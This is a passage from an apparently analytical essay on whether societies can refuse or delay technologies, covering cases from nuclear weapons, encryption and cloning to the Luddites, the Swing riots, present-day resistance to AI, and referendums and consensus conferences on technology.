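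Another reply is that nuclear bombs are hard to make. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, give this as the reason the Non-Proliferation Treaty has done so well. Robichaud thinks the obstacle was mainly political, since Pakistan and North Korea built bombs with modest means. Both may be right. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, conspicuous plants can produce. Other governments therefore have time to offer protection, refuse exports or threaten sanctions. The substitutes test leaves out this kind of obstacle.

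The determinist's best reply is that other countries built nuclear weapons even though Sweden chose not to, and the countries that have them kept building more. The United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 warheads aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence against the claim that every country must adopt a decisive weapon, but not against the claim that at least one will.

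The restraint may not last, either. The last remaining treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026, and in May a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) reported a survey in which most South Koreans wanted nuclear weapons, and Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Iran, at war with the United States, as undecided about staying in the treaty. According to the Taipei Times (2024), defenders of the treaty argue that how fast the bomb spreads matters as much as how many countries have it. By that measure the treaty's record is good, because five countries tested nuclear weapons in the first twenty years of the nuclear age and only North Korea has joined them since 1998.

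### Germs and gas

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development and possession. The American decision fits the substitutes test, because a country with hydrogen bombs had little need for weapons that act slowly and may infect the side that releases them.

The Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too, but it signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The government blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors and still has none. In 2001 major powers blocked a protocol that would have provided for verification (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*). The American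 government has accused Russia and North Korea of still running programmes.

Scharre and Lamberth still rate the convention as generally successful, which is reasonable if success means that armies don't use germs in battle. But as a ban on possession, it failed for two decades in the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme. The Soviet case is also a problem for the substitutes test, because two governments with similar arsenals judged the same weapon's value quite differently.

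Poison gas is harder for the determinist to explain. It has military value, since even the threat of it makes soldiers fight in masks, which limit their sight and breathing. Yet in the Second World War Germany, Britain and the United States did not use it against one another's armies, even while bombing one another's cities or preparing to. Scharre and Lamberth attribute such restraint mostly to fear of reprisal. Japan did use gas on the battlefield in China, and Syria's government later gassed its own people, but neither group of victims could retaliate with gas. A determinist could say that a weapon offers no real advantage if the enemy can retaliate with it. But then its use depends much more on how rivals respond to each other than on what the gas itself can do.

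### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. The Tokugawa shogunate began taking control of gunmaking in 1607. The American writer Noel Perrin made this famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which presented Japan as having turned back from an advanced weapon to the sword. Scharre and Lamberth list the shogunate's policy as an effective ban on production that lasted about 250 years.

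Historians of Japan have raised serious objections to the claim that the country gave up guns. The shogunate licensed gunsmiths rather than abolishing them, and regional lords kept guns in their arsenals. David Howell has shown that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to frighten boar and deer away from crops. Armies wanted fewer guns mainly because there was hardly any fighting between 1638 and the 1850s. The shogunate had also beaten its rivals and shut out most foreigners, so it had little to gain from better guns and good reason to keep them from everyone else.

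This case would rightly qualify under Maas's rule, but it was a peacetime state monopoly rather than a refusal. It fits the substitutes test well. It also fits Dafoe's theory, since the policy did not last once military competition returned.

### Codes, clones and edited embryos

Encryption is the clearest success for the substitutes test. An eavesdropper can break a cipher by trying every possible key, and each bit added to the key doubles the number of possibilities. In the 1990s the American government generally limited exported software to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 computers. A 128-bit key has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many possibilities.

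Banks and shops had no substitute for stronger encryption, and it was easy to copy. Officials investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years without charging him. Meanwhile, his supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad for others to scan. The government dropped most of the export limits in January 2000. The limits had lasted longer than the five years that Barnett and colleagues allow, and they affected how software was designed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using weak keys built for the old export rules.

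Societies have so far refused human cloning. After scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning people, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparent counterexample, but argue that any competitive advantage would take decades to arrive and that only about a generation has passed. Animal cloning gives their argument some support, since breeders in Argentina clone champion polo ponies, and the clones can compete within a few years.

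Safety is a simpler explanation for the early restraint on human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and few doctors would have tried a procedure with those odds on women. The case also shows that "advantage" in the test has to mean advantage over rivals. Some grieving parents would pay a great deal for a genetic copy of a dead child and would have it in nine months, but no country falls behind because its neighbours permit cloning.

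Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit, has already been used once despite efforts to restrain it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on embryo editing prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. Most families who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease have a good substitute, because a clinic can test their embryos and implant one without the disease. Testing would not help parents who wanted to add a trait that none of their embryos had, so restraint will be harder to maintain if parents demand such traits. In 2025 Preventive, an American company, raised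 about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

### Children in the cotton mills

Instead of refusing a technology, a society can redirect it by changing its form or the way people work with it. In the debate over Britain's Factory Bill of 1844, even the reformer Lord Ashley argued as if the machines had fixed requirements, saying that improvements in them tended to replace men with women and children. Sir James Graham warned about foreign competition and said that shorter hours would lower wages and conflict with the time needed to recover the cost of machinery. According to Feenberg, Graham and his allies called regulation a "false principle of humanity".

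In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior gave mill owners their best-known calculation, arguing that a cotton mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of the day. A simplified example shows his mistake. Suppose a mill sells £12,000 of cloth a year on a 12-hour day, and an 11-hour day cuts output by a twelfth while the workers' pay stays the same.

| | 12-hour day | 11-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | £12,000 | £11,000 |
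| Raw cotton | £6,000 | £5,500 |
| Wages | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Machinery and buildings | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Profit | £1,000 | £500 |

A mill that gives up the last hour of work keeps half of its profit. It loses £1,000 in sales, which equals the whole year's profit, but it also buys less cotton because it makes less cloth. If the workers are less tired and produce 9 per cent more per hour, the mill keeps all of its profit. Factory work became more intense after the reform, which suggests that something like this happened.

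Parliament went further in 1847 and limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Owners evaded the law for some years by employing these workers in relays. The predicted ruin did not happen, and British mills used about twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1844.

This is strong evidence against Graham's forecast, but weaker evidence that the law itself removed children from the factories. The number of children working half-days in textile mills rose until the 1870s, and the half-time system ended only in 1921. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued that child labour declined mainly because incomes rose and new machines needed fewer children. The reformers also had motives besides freeing the workers. Ashley complained that factory women were forming clubs, drinking and smoking, and taking over men's privileges.

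### How solar power became cheap

Drago uses renewable energy as his main example of redirection, because governments and investors supported it for decades before it could compete. In the mid-1970s solar panels cost about $100 per watt in today's money and were worth buying only for satellites and a few remote sites. By 2020 they cost well under 50 cents per watt. Drago overstates the result when he says renewables produce close to half of electricity. They supply about a third of the world's electricity, and much of that comes from old hydroelectric dams.

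Public money paid for much of the early work on solar power. Japan and the United States funded research after the oil shock of 1973. Germany then created a large market with a law passed in 2000, which required grid companies to buy solar power at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Households covered the difference through a surcharge that reached nearly 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. Chinese manufacturers, with support from their own government, built enormous factories to serve this market and others.

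Subsidies worked because solar panels get cheaper as companies make more of them. Each doubling of total production has reduced the price by roughly 20 per cent. At that rate, after ten doublings total production has grown about a thousandfold and the price has fallen to about 11 per cent of what it was. The early doublings require relatively few panels, so they are fairly cheap to subsidise. In Brian Arthur's terms, the subsidies came before coal and gas had an unbeatable lead.

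When solar panels were expensive, private buyers had little reason to pay for the production that made them cheaper. Solar power may have been bound to become cheap eventually, as a determinist could argue, but a delay of several decades would have meant much more carbon dioxide in the air.

Solar power shows that a society can make substitutes, whereas the test used by Barnett and colleagues treats them as something a society either has or lacks. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, are another example. American manufacturers cut back research on alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when regulation seemed likely again. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then guaranteed a market for the alternatives, and countries have since phased out nearly all chlorofluorocarbons. Substitutes made this restraint possible, as the test predicts, but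 political pressure helped produce them.

### Counting beyond the famous cases

Hand-picked examples can't show how often restraint works. Scharre and Lamberth come closest to a general count for weapons, listing 44 attempts at control, from ancient India to 2008, and rating the result of each. Their ratings fall into the following groups.

| Result | Attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or mostly successful | 25 | Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 |
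| Mixed or partial | 4 | Limits on missile exports, 1987 |
| Successful, then collapsed | 3 | Ban on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 |
| Short-lived | 3 | Limits on battleships, 1922 |
| Failed | 6 | Church ban on crossbows, 1139 |
| Unknown | 3 | Ban on fire-tipped weapons, ancient India |

Of the 41 attempts at arms control with a known result, 61 per cent succeeded. That figure excludes the cases where states never tried, and Scharre and Lamberth say that states usually compete in weapons without trying to control them. Several of the successes were easy because few generals wanted to put weapons in the places concerned. Four of them keep weapons off the moon, the seabed and Antarctica, or weapons of mass destruction out of space. Scharre and Lamberth agree with the determinists that a weapon's military value matters most, but they don't think it decides everything. Simple bans on a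 whole class of weapon did better than complicated rules about its use, and agreements that needed few countries did better than those that needed many.

Some of these ratings are now out of date. The American and Russian limits on warheads, rated a success, have lapsed. The 1997 ban on landmines was rated generally successful, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear Russia. This is what Dafoe's theory would predict.

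Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The study examined how the agreements were written, not whether states obeyed them, so it can't confirm how often the agreements succeeded.

Evidence on civilian technology is thinner. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study. AI Impacts uses a stricter definition, counting only cases in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would not soon fall on themselves. By October 2023 it had investigated three cases and listed 11 more as plausible. *Efficacy of AI Activism* spent two to five hours on each of six cases and concluded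 that protest had helped to restrain several technologies.

The motive for rejecting a technology is often the hardest thing to establish. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. They reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, then compared the reasons they found with cases from a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. The reasons fell into six groups: ethics, feedback from the people affected, technical problems, office politics, lack of resources, and law. Since many of the reasons had nothing to do with ethics, a list of unbuilt technologies may include many that were dropped because they were too expensive or didn't work.

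### Can "only delayed" be refuted?

The substitutes test fits nuclear power, encryption, cloning and Japanese guns. It fits less well for neutral countries without nuclear weapons and for geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and no other method would work as fast. Scientists proposed it in 1974, but opposition has stopped even small experiments, and Harvard abandoned a planned balloon flight in 2024. A determinist can point out that the whole world would benefit, so no country falls behind by waiting. A company called Stardust also raised $60 million in 2025 to develop the technology, so the refusal may be ending.

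Drago's complaint about unfalsifiable claims applies to such cases, because a determinist can always say that the advantage wasn't large enough yet. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by judging the size of the advantage before seeing whether a society adopts the technology. Such judgements exist for nuclear weapons. In 1960, most experts thought the bomb so valuable that any country able to build one would do so, but most of those countries did not.

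The claim that a technology "was only delayed" needs a date, because without one it can't be refuted or used to predict what will happen by any given time. Suppose a determinist predicts that half of the countries that seriously consider the bomb will have it within twenty years, and half of the remainder in each twenty years after that. After fifty years the share still without it should be 0.5^2.5, or about 18 per cent. That would be five or six of Bleek's 31 countries, but 21 never got it. The comparison is rough, because some of the 21 lacked the means and the countries did not all start at once, but the gap is too wide for the prediction to be right.

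A technology can also be delayed until it is no longer needed. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered bomber that could have stayed in the air for days. The reactor needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and a crash would have scattered radioactive material. By the time President Kennedy cancelled the project, long-range missiles could do the bomber's job, and no air force has needed a nuclear-powered bomber since.

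## Resistance to new technology and the claim that it is inevitable

Even a delay in adopting a new technology matters to people whose living depends on the old method, and some have used force to get one. The best known are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 and signed threatening letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Many of them did not object to new machines, although "Luddite" now means anyone who dislikes new technology.

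### What the Luddites wanted

The movement began among the stocking-knitters of Nottinghamshire, who used a knitting frame invented more than two hundred years earlier. They objected to how some employers used it. These employers paid less than the customary rate, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship, and made cheap stockings that soon came apart at the seams because they were cut from wide sheets of knitted cloth. Bands of knitters went out at night and smashed perhaps a thousand frames in a year. They mostly chose the frames of offending employers and often left others in the same village alone. The knitters also sought a bill to regulate the trade, which the House of Commons passed in 1812 but the House of Lords rejected.

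Yorkshire's croppers opposed gig mills and shearing frames, which could do their work with far fewer men. The work, raising the nap on woollen cloth and trimming it with heavy hand shears, was skilled and well paid. A law from the 1550s banned gig mills, and the croppers spent years asking Parliament to enforce it, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. In April 1812 more than a hundred men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where the defenders fatally wounded two of them. Later that month, Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

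The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties, more than the future Duke of Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, though Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

In a 1952 essay, the historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking like that in Nottinghamshire "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal, and knitters who worked in scattered villages could not easily organise a strike or keep others from taking their places. Breaking the knitting frames stopped production as a strike would, and also prevented strike-breakers from using them. *Machine-Breaking in England and France* describes how George Rudé took up Hobsbawm's phrase and argued that crowds were also defending traditional values.

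Hobsbawm's reading fits well in Nottinghamshire, where some employers did raise their rates. It fits less well in Yorkshire, as Hobsbawm recognised when he treated hostility to labour-saving machines as a separate kind of machine-breaking. The croppers there lost badly. According to a petition of 1817, the number of gig mills in Yorkshire had risen from 5 to 72 since 1806, and 1,170 of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work. But even they had considered compromises. The historian E. P. Thompson found proposals to bring in the machines gradually, or to tax machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard and give the money to croppers looking for work.

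### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The largest wave of machine-breaking came in 1830, when farm labourers across southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines, burned ricks and barns, and demanded higher wages in letters signed "Captain Swing". Labourers had threshed by hand through the winter, separating grain from its husks when farms had little other work, and threshing provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

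Historians had long blamed the riots on the machines, a poor harvest, low wages and the enclosure of common land. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in official farming surveys, and matched these to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with one.

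This difference may misstate the machines' effect on riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. The threat of a riot can't change the soil, so if parishes with lighter soil had both more machines and more riots, the machines are a likely cause. Machines and riots were both about twice as common on the lightest soils as on the heaviest, whereas before 1830 soil had made no clear difference to unrest.

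By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, although the average parish had only 0.3. The figure is so high partly because the records omit most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines, but a bad year for wheat might have hurt labourers in wheat-growing parishes even without the machines.

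The machine's association with riots was a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work. It was stronger where enclosure had taken away the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. In an American Economic Association summary of the research, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry.

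The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But the labourers had delayed the spread of the machines. Collins reports in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that many farmers put their machines away after the riots, either to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to. Machines spread faster again after 1835, as farms needed more labour, and especially after 1850, when workers were leaving the countryside. By the 1880s, machines threshed nearly all of Britain's grain.

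A determinist can fairly point out that farmers did eventually adopt threshing machines. But the machines spread fastest only after 1850, when a labourer aged 30 during the Swing riots of 1830 would have been over 50, and by then they were replacing men who had already left for the towns. Employers also remembered the riots. According to Collins, many at first threshed only their wheat by machine and kept barley for the flail, to avoid putting too many people out of work at once. Nobody can say how much of the delay the riots caused, because cheap labour also gave farmers a reason to wait. Hobsbawm and Rudé nevertheless judged Swing the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century.

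### Resistance to AI

People who resist artificial intelligence today are mostly trying to limit where others use it. Education Week reported that in September 2026 New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Workers have also bargained over the use of AI. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees.

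Other campaigns try to keep data centres out of particular places. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to how much water and power it would use in a desert. The developer switched to a design cooled mainly by air and continued with its plans outside the city limits.

A few campaigns aim to stop the most advanced AI altogether. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

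Many people share the campaigners' unease. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. In a survey of 2,055 adults in Britain, reported in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42 per cent said they deliberately limited how much AI they used. The share who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent in June 2026. That is a small change, given that chance alone could produce a gap of about three points between two surveys of this size.

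Such polls don't show how much people would give up to slow AI down. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* comes closer, reporting a survey in which two-thirds wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development. More than half also supported funding retraining through a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, similar to the tax the croppers' friends proposed on machine-finished cloth.

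In the King's College London survey, 70 per cent of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. One saw "a vast difference between stopping using AI and stopping being exposed to AI". A person can decline to open a chatbot but can't easily stop an employer from using one to sort job applications. This weakens any argument that people's use of AI shows they have accepted it. Yet many of the same people limit their use, so believing a technology is unavoidable does not always make people passive.

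### What calling a technology inevitable does

Kate Devlin, who co-wrote the King's survey, argues in *Down with AI doom* (2026) that technological determinism makes change "seem inevitable when it is actually a choice". If she is right, people who call AI inevitable may be weakening resistance to it, whether they mean to or not.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this effect in the United States Senate. She studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and found that most came from the technology industry. She then grouped passages of testimony, each one to six lines long, by theme. Three beliefs recurred among both industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable,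 and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", an image Senator Cory Booker had used in an earlier hearing. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of a proposed pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI down.

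The hearings show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar terms, but they are weaker evidence of what effect this talk had. Leach coded the passages alone and did not count how often each theme appeared. She gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. She also did not compare these senators with others who had not heard the testimony. Booker spoke of the genie before Dally did, so he can't have got the image from Dally. Blumenthal did not expect anyone to pause AI, but he evidently thought he could still do a good deal about it. In September 2023, he and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced models.

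Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses called AI unstoppable but warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. The two claims are compatible if someone will build AI regardless of American law, and the law affects only where it is built. That version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it depends on what other countries do.

Researchers can also find determinism too easily. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three camps: people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, people who want to accelerate it, and critics of its present harms. They say that each camp treats AI's future as predetermined and that this narrows the policies people consider. But the text on extinction calls for an international halt, so it predicts disaster only if nobody acts, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves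 report that the critics see AI as something people can reshape or reject.

*Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) explains more fully how such beliefs block democratic politics. A "governing mentality" is a set of seldom-examined assumptions that shapes which choices people consider. Someone who assumes that engineers ought to build whatever they can build will ask only how society should adapt. When politicians share this assumption, nobody proposes a vote on the technology, so it is never voted down. Companies then set the course of technology, which makes it look even more autonomous, in what Dotson calls a vicious circle.

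His example is the word "agribusiness". In the mid-twentieth century, American officials and companies used it to present large, centralised farms as the next stage of progress. Farm policy moved towards subsidies for corporations, and anyone who now argues for smaller farms has to contend with decades of investment in large ones. The word probably helped to change policy, but the companies that stood to gain from the subsidies also had lobbyists.

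In *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, a reply to Dotson, Hess (2015) agrees that beliefs matter but says they can't explain the barrier to democratic control of technology alone, because interests and institutions matter too. "Permissionless innovation", for instance, spread through American politics because large corporations and conservative donors had spent years building think tanks and media outlets that favoured deregulation. Hess therefore thinks reformers need allies with comparable power, such as trade unions, small businesses or rival industries, as well as better arguments. Dotson replied to his commentators that he still wanted scholars to attack these beliefs more directly and in more places.

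The history of the machine-breakers supports Hess's argument. The croppers clearly did not think gig mills were inevitable, since they tried to have the law against the mills enforced. They lost because few of them could vote and the army backed the mill owners. But Dotson's theory may apply better to a country where most adults can vote and polls show that they want AI development to slow down. If their representatives still do nothing, it may be because they think nothing can be done, or because they need the industry's money. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by checking whether politicians who receive none of that money are more willing to support limits.

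### How the belief can come true

A belief in inevitability can also affect the people who build the technology, by changing what they expect of one another. In a stag hunt like the one described earlier, where a country should hold back only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will, a small loss of confidence can start a race. Suppose two countries each see a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back. A respected adviser then tells both governments that nobody can stop the technology, and each lowers its estimate to 45 per cent. Both countries build it, which makes the adviser appear to have been right.

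The two governments can end up racing even if neither believes the adviser. Suppose a country thinks restraint is possible. It expects a rival who also thinks so to hold back with a probability of 80 per cent, but a rival who thinks the technology is inevitable to build it certainly. If *q* is the chance that the rival thinks the technology is inevitable, the chance of restraint is 0.8 × (1 − *q*), which falls below one half once *q* is more than 37.5 per cent. The country can therefore race against a rival that is probably open to restraint, because it can't rule out that the rival has given up on it. Governments have good reason to suspect this of one another. A 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which Oldenburg and Papyshev describe, found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable.

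The belief can weaken resistance in the same way. A worker who would join most of her colleagues in refusing a new system may not want to refuse alone. If she hears that the system is coming whatever anyone does, she may expect fewer colleagues to refuse, even if she doesn't believe the claim herself.

The American "missile gap" shows how a mistaken fear of a rival's weapons can encourage the rival to build them. In the 1960 election campaign John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful. The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States. The mistaken fear was one cause of this Soviet build-up, and others included the Soviet humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

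Determinists can reasonably reply that people may call a technology inevitable because they have correctly judged the competitive pressure. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, persuading everyone that restraint is possible would change nothing. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so its executives gain when people believe AI is unstoppable, but their gain doesn't make the belief false.

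Correctly predicting that everyone will race doesn't show that a race is inevitable, because in a stag hunt that belief is correct once everyone holds it. The test is whether they would still race if they came to expect restraint from each other. The American atomic bomb project came close to providing such a test. Many scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. The project continued without the fear of a German bomb that may have been necessary to start it.

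This is evidence that expectations don't explain everything, but it doesn't show that competition made the bomb inevitable. The war with Japan continued, some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and the project had by then acquired much of what Thomas Hughes called momentum. A similar test for AI would require reliable evidence that a leading rival had stopped. Until governments or companies have such evidence, each can say, without anyone being able to check, that it is only responding to the others.

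### The machine, its owners or its terms

Some resistance to technology would end if the same machine were introduced on different terms. The simplest way to identify such cases is to ask what the objectors would accept. Nottinghamshire's knitters went on using their frames, and better pay would have satisfied many of them. Hollywood's writers accepted AI in the studios once they had some control over how it affected their work. The Swing riots are a mixed case. Collins says that labourers were not especially fond of the flail, since hand-threshing was hard, dusty and monotonous. They reasoned that the machine would leave them poorer unless farmers spent the savings on other work.

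Objections to a technology's owners call for a different test, which is whether people would accept the same technology from someone else. Euronews (2026) cites the group QuitGPT as an example of the anti-AI movements now forming, but a person who gives up ChatGPT can switch to another company's chatbot. Devlin thinks resentment of the big technology companies is growing because people feel powerless against them. If this resentment were the main source of resistance, people who distrust the companies should be especially keen to regulate AI.

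*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who thought AI was risky, and those who knew more about it, were more likely to support regulation, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. This suggests that people worry about AI regardless of who makes it. But the analysis compared people who saw the same level of risk, so if distrust of a company makes its product seem risky, the comparison would hide part of the effect of distrust. A better test would describe the same AI system to everyone, tell some people that a company owns it and others that a public body does, and compare their support for limits.

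Even people who want to halt frontier AI often set conditions for ending the halt. In October 2025, many scientists and public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement didn't specify how to measure public support, and a poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly might give different answers.

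One protest can also bring together people with different objections. Cooling Project Blue with air might satisfy a Tucson resident who was worried about water, but not a neighbour who feared for her job or one who thought nobody should build such powerful AI. A developer who calls all of them opponents of technology will overlook those it could have satisfied.

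## What happens when the public is asked to decide

For about fifty years, governments have been asking people about their objections to particular technologies. These exercises differ in how much participants learned, whether the results were binding, and whether people still approved of the results years later, and few have done well on all three.

### Two referendums

Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and only then held a referendum on whether to switch it on. According to *The year 1978*, a history on the plant's website, 1,606,308 people (50.47 per cent) voted against and 1,576,839 (49.53 per cent) voted in favour on 5 November 1978. The reactor would have started if 14,735 of those opponents, about one voter in 216, had voted in favour.

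The result was binding because parliament had put a law authorising the plant to the voters, who rejected it. *The AAI-Page* (1998), in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, calls this the first binding national referendum on nuclear energy in the world. On 15 December parliament went further than the vote required and banned all electricity from nuclear fission.

The voters may not have been judging the reactor. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted the plant and hinted that he might resign if he lost. The museum Haus der Geschichte Österreich says that the main opposition party, the ÖVP, turned against nuclear power "overnight" and campaigned harder after the hint. Some of its supporters must have voted mainly to get rid of Kreisky, and the margin was so small that they may have decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election with a larger majority.

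Supporters of the plant tried to reverse the ban until March 1985, when the owners agreed to wind up the company. By then, according to *After the referendum*, Zwentendorf had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, without producing any electricity. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended the argument, and in 1999 parliament put the ban into constitutional law. The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021) treats opposition to nuclear power as a settled national attitude. Austrians came to endorse the decision partly because of an accident that nobody could have predicted in 1978, and partly because two large parties stopped disagreeing about it. Nobody had asked the voters what should replace the reactor, and the replacement was largely a coal-fired power station a few miles away.

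Switzerland voted on a technology at an earlier stage. On 27 November 2005, against the government's advice, 55.7 per cent of voters approved a five-year moratorium on the commercial growing of genetically modified crops. The moratorium caused little disruption, because hardly any Swiss farmers wanted to grow the crops. It did not restrict research, and the government paid for a national programme to study the risks and benefits.

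In 2012 the programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from genetically modified crops. Parliament has repeatedly extended the moratorium anyway, so a five-year pause has lasted more than twenty years. David Collingridge would have liked the original design, which was easy to reverse and had a review date, but the research had little effect on the reviews. Defenders of the moratorium can answer that safety was never their only concern, since many Swiss farmers rely on a reputation for natural food, and the programme expected them to gain little from the crops. Repeated renewal by an elected parliament is reasonable, though indirect, evidence that the public still approves.

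### Fifteen Danes and 37,000 questionnaires

Everyone can vote in a referendum, but almost nobody has a good reason to study the question. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament set up in the 1980s, instead gave a small group of people a reason to study it. For each of its consensus conferences, the Board wrote to a random sample of adults and chose about fifteen of those who replied, so that the panel varied in age, sex, education and occupation.

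The panel spent two weekends reading about the technology, writing questions and helping to choose the experts who would answer them. At the conference, which lasted three or four days, the experts answered in public and the panel cross-examined them. The panel members then wrote a report by themselves, working late into the night until they all accepted the wording. The experts could correct only factual errors. Finally, the panel presented the report to journalists and politicians.

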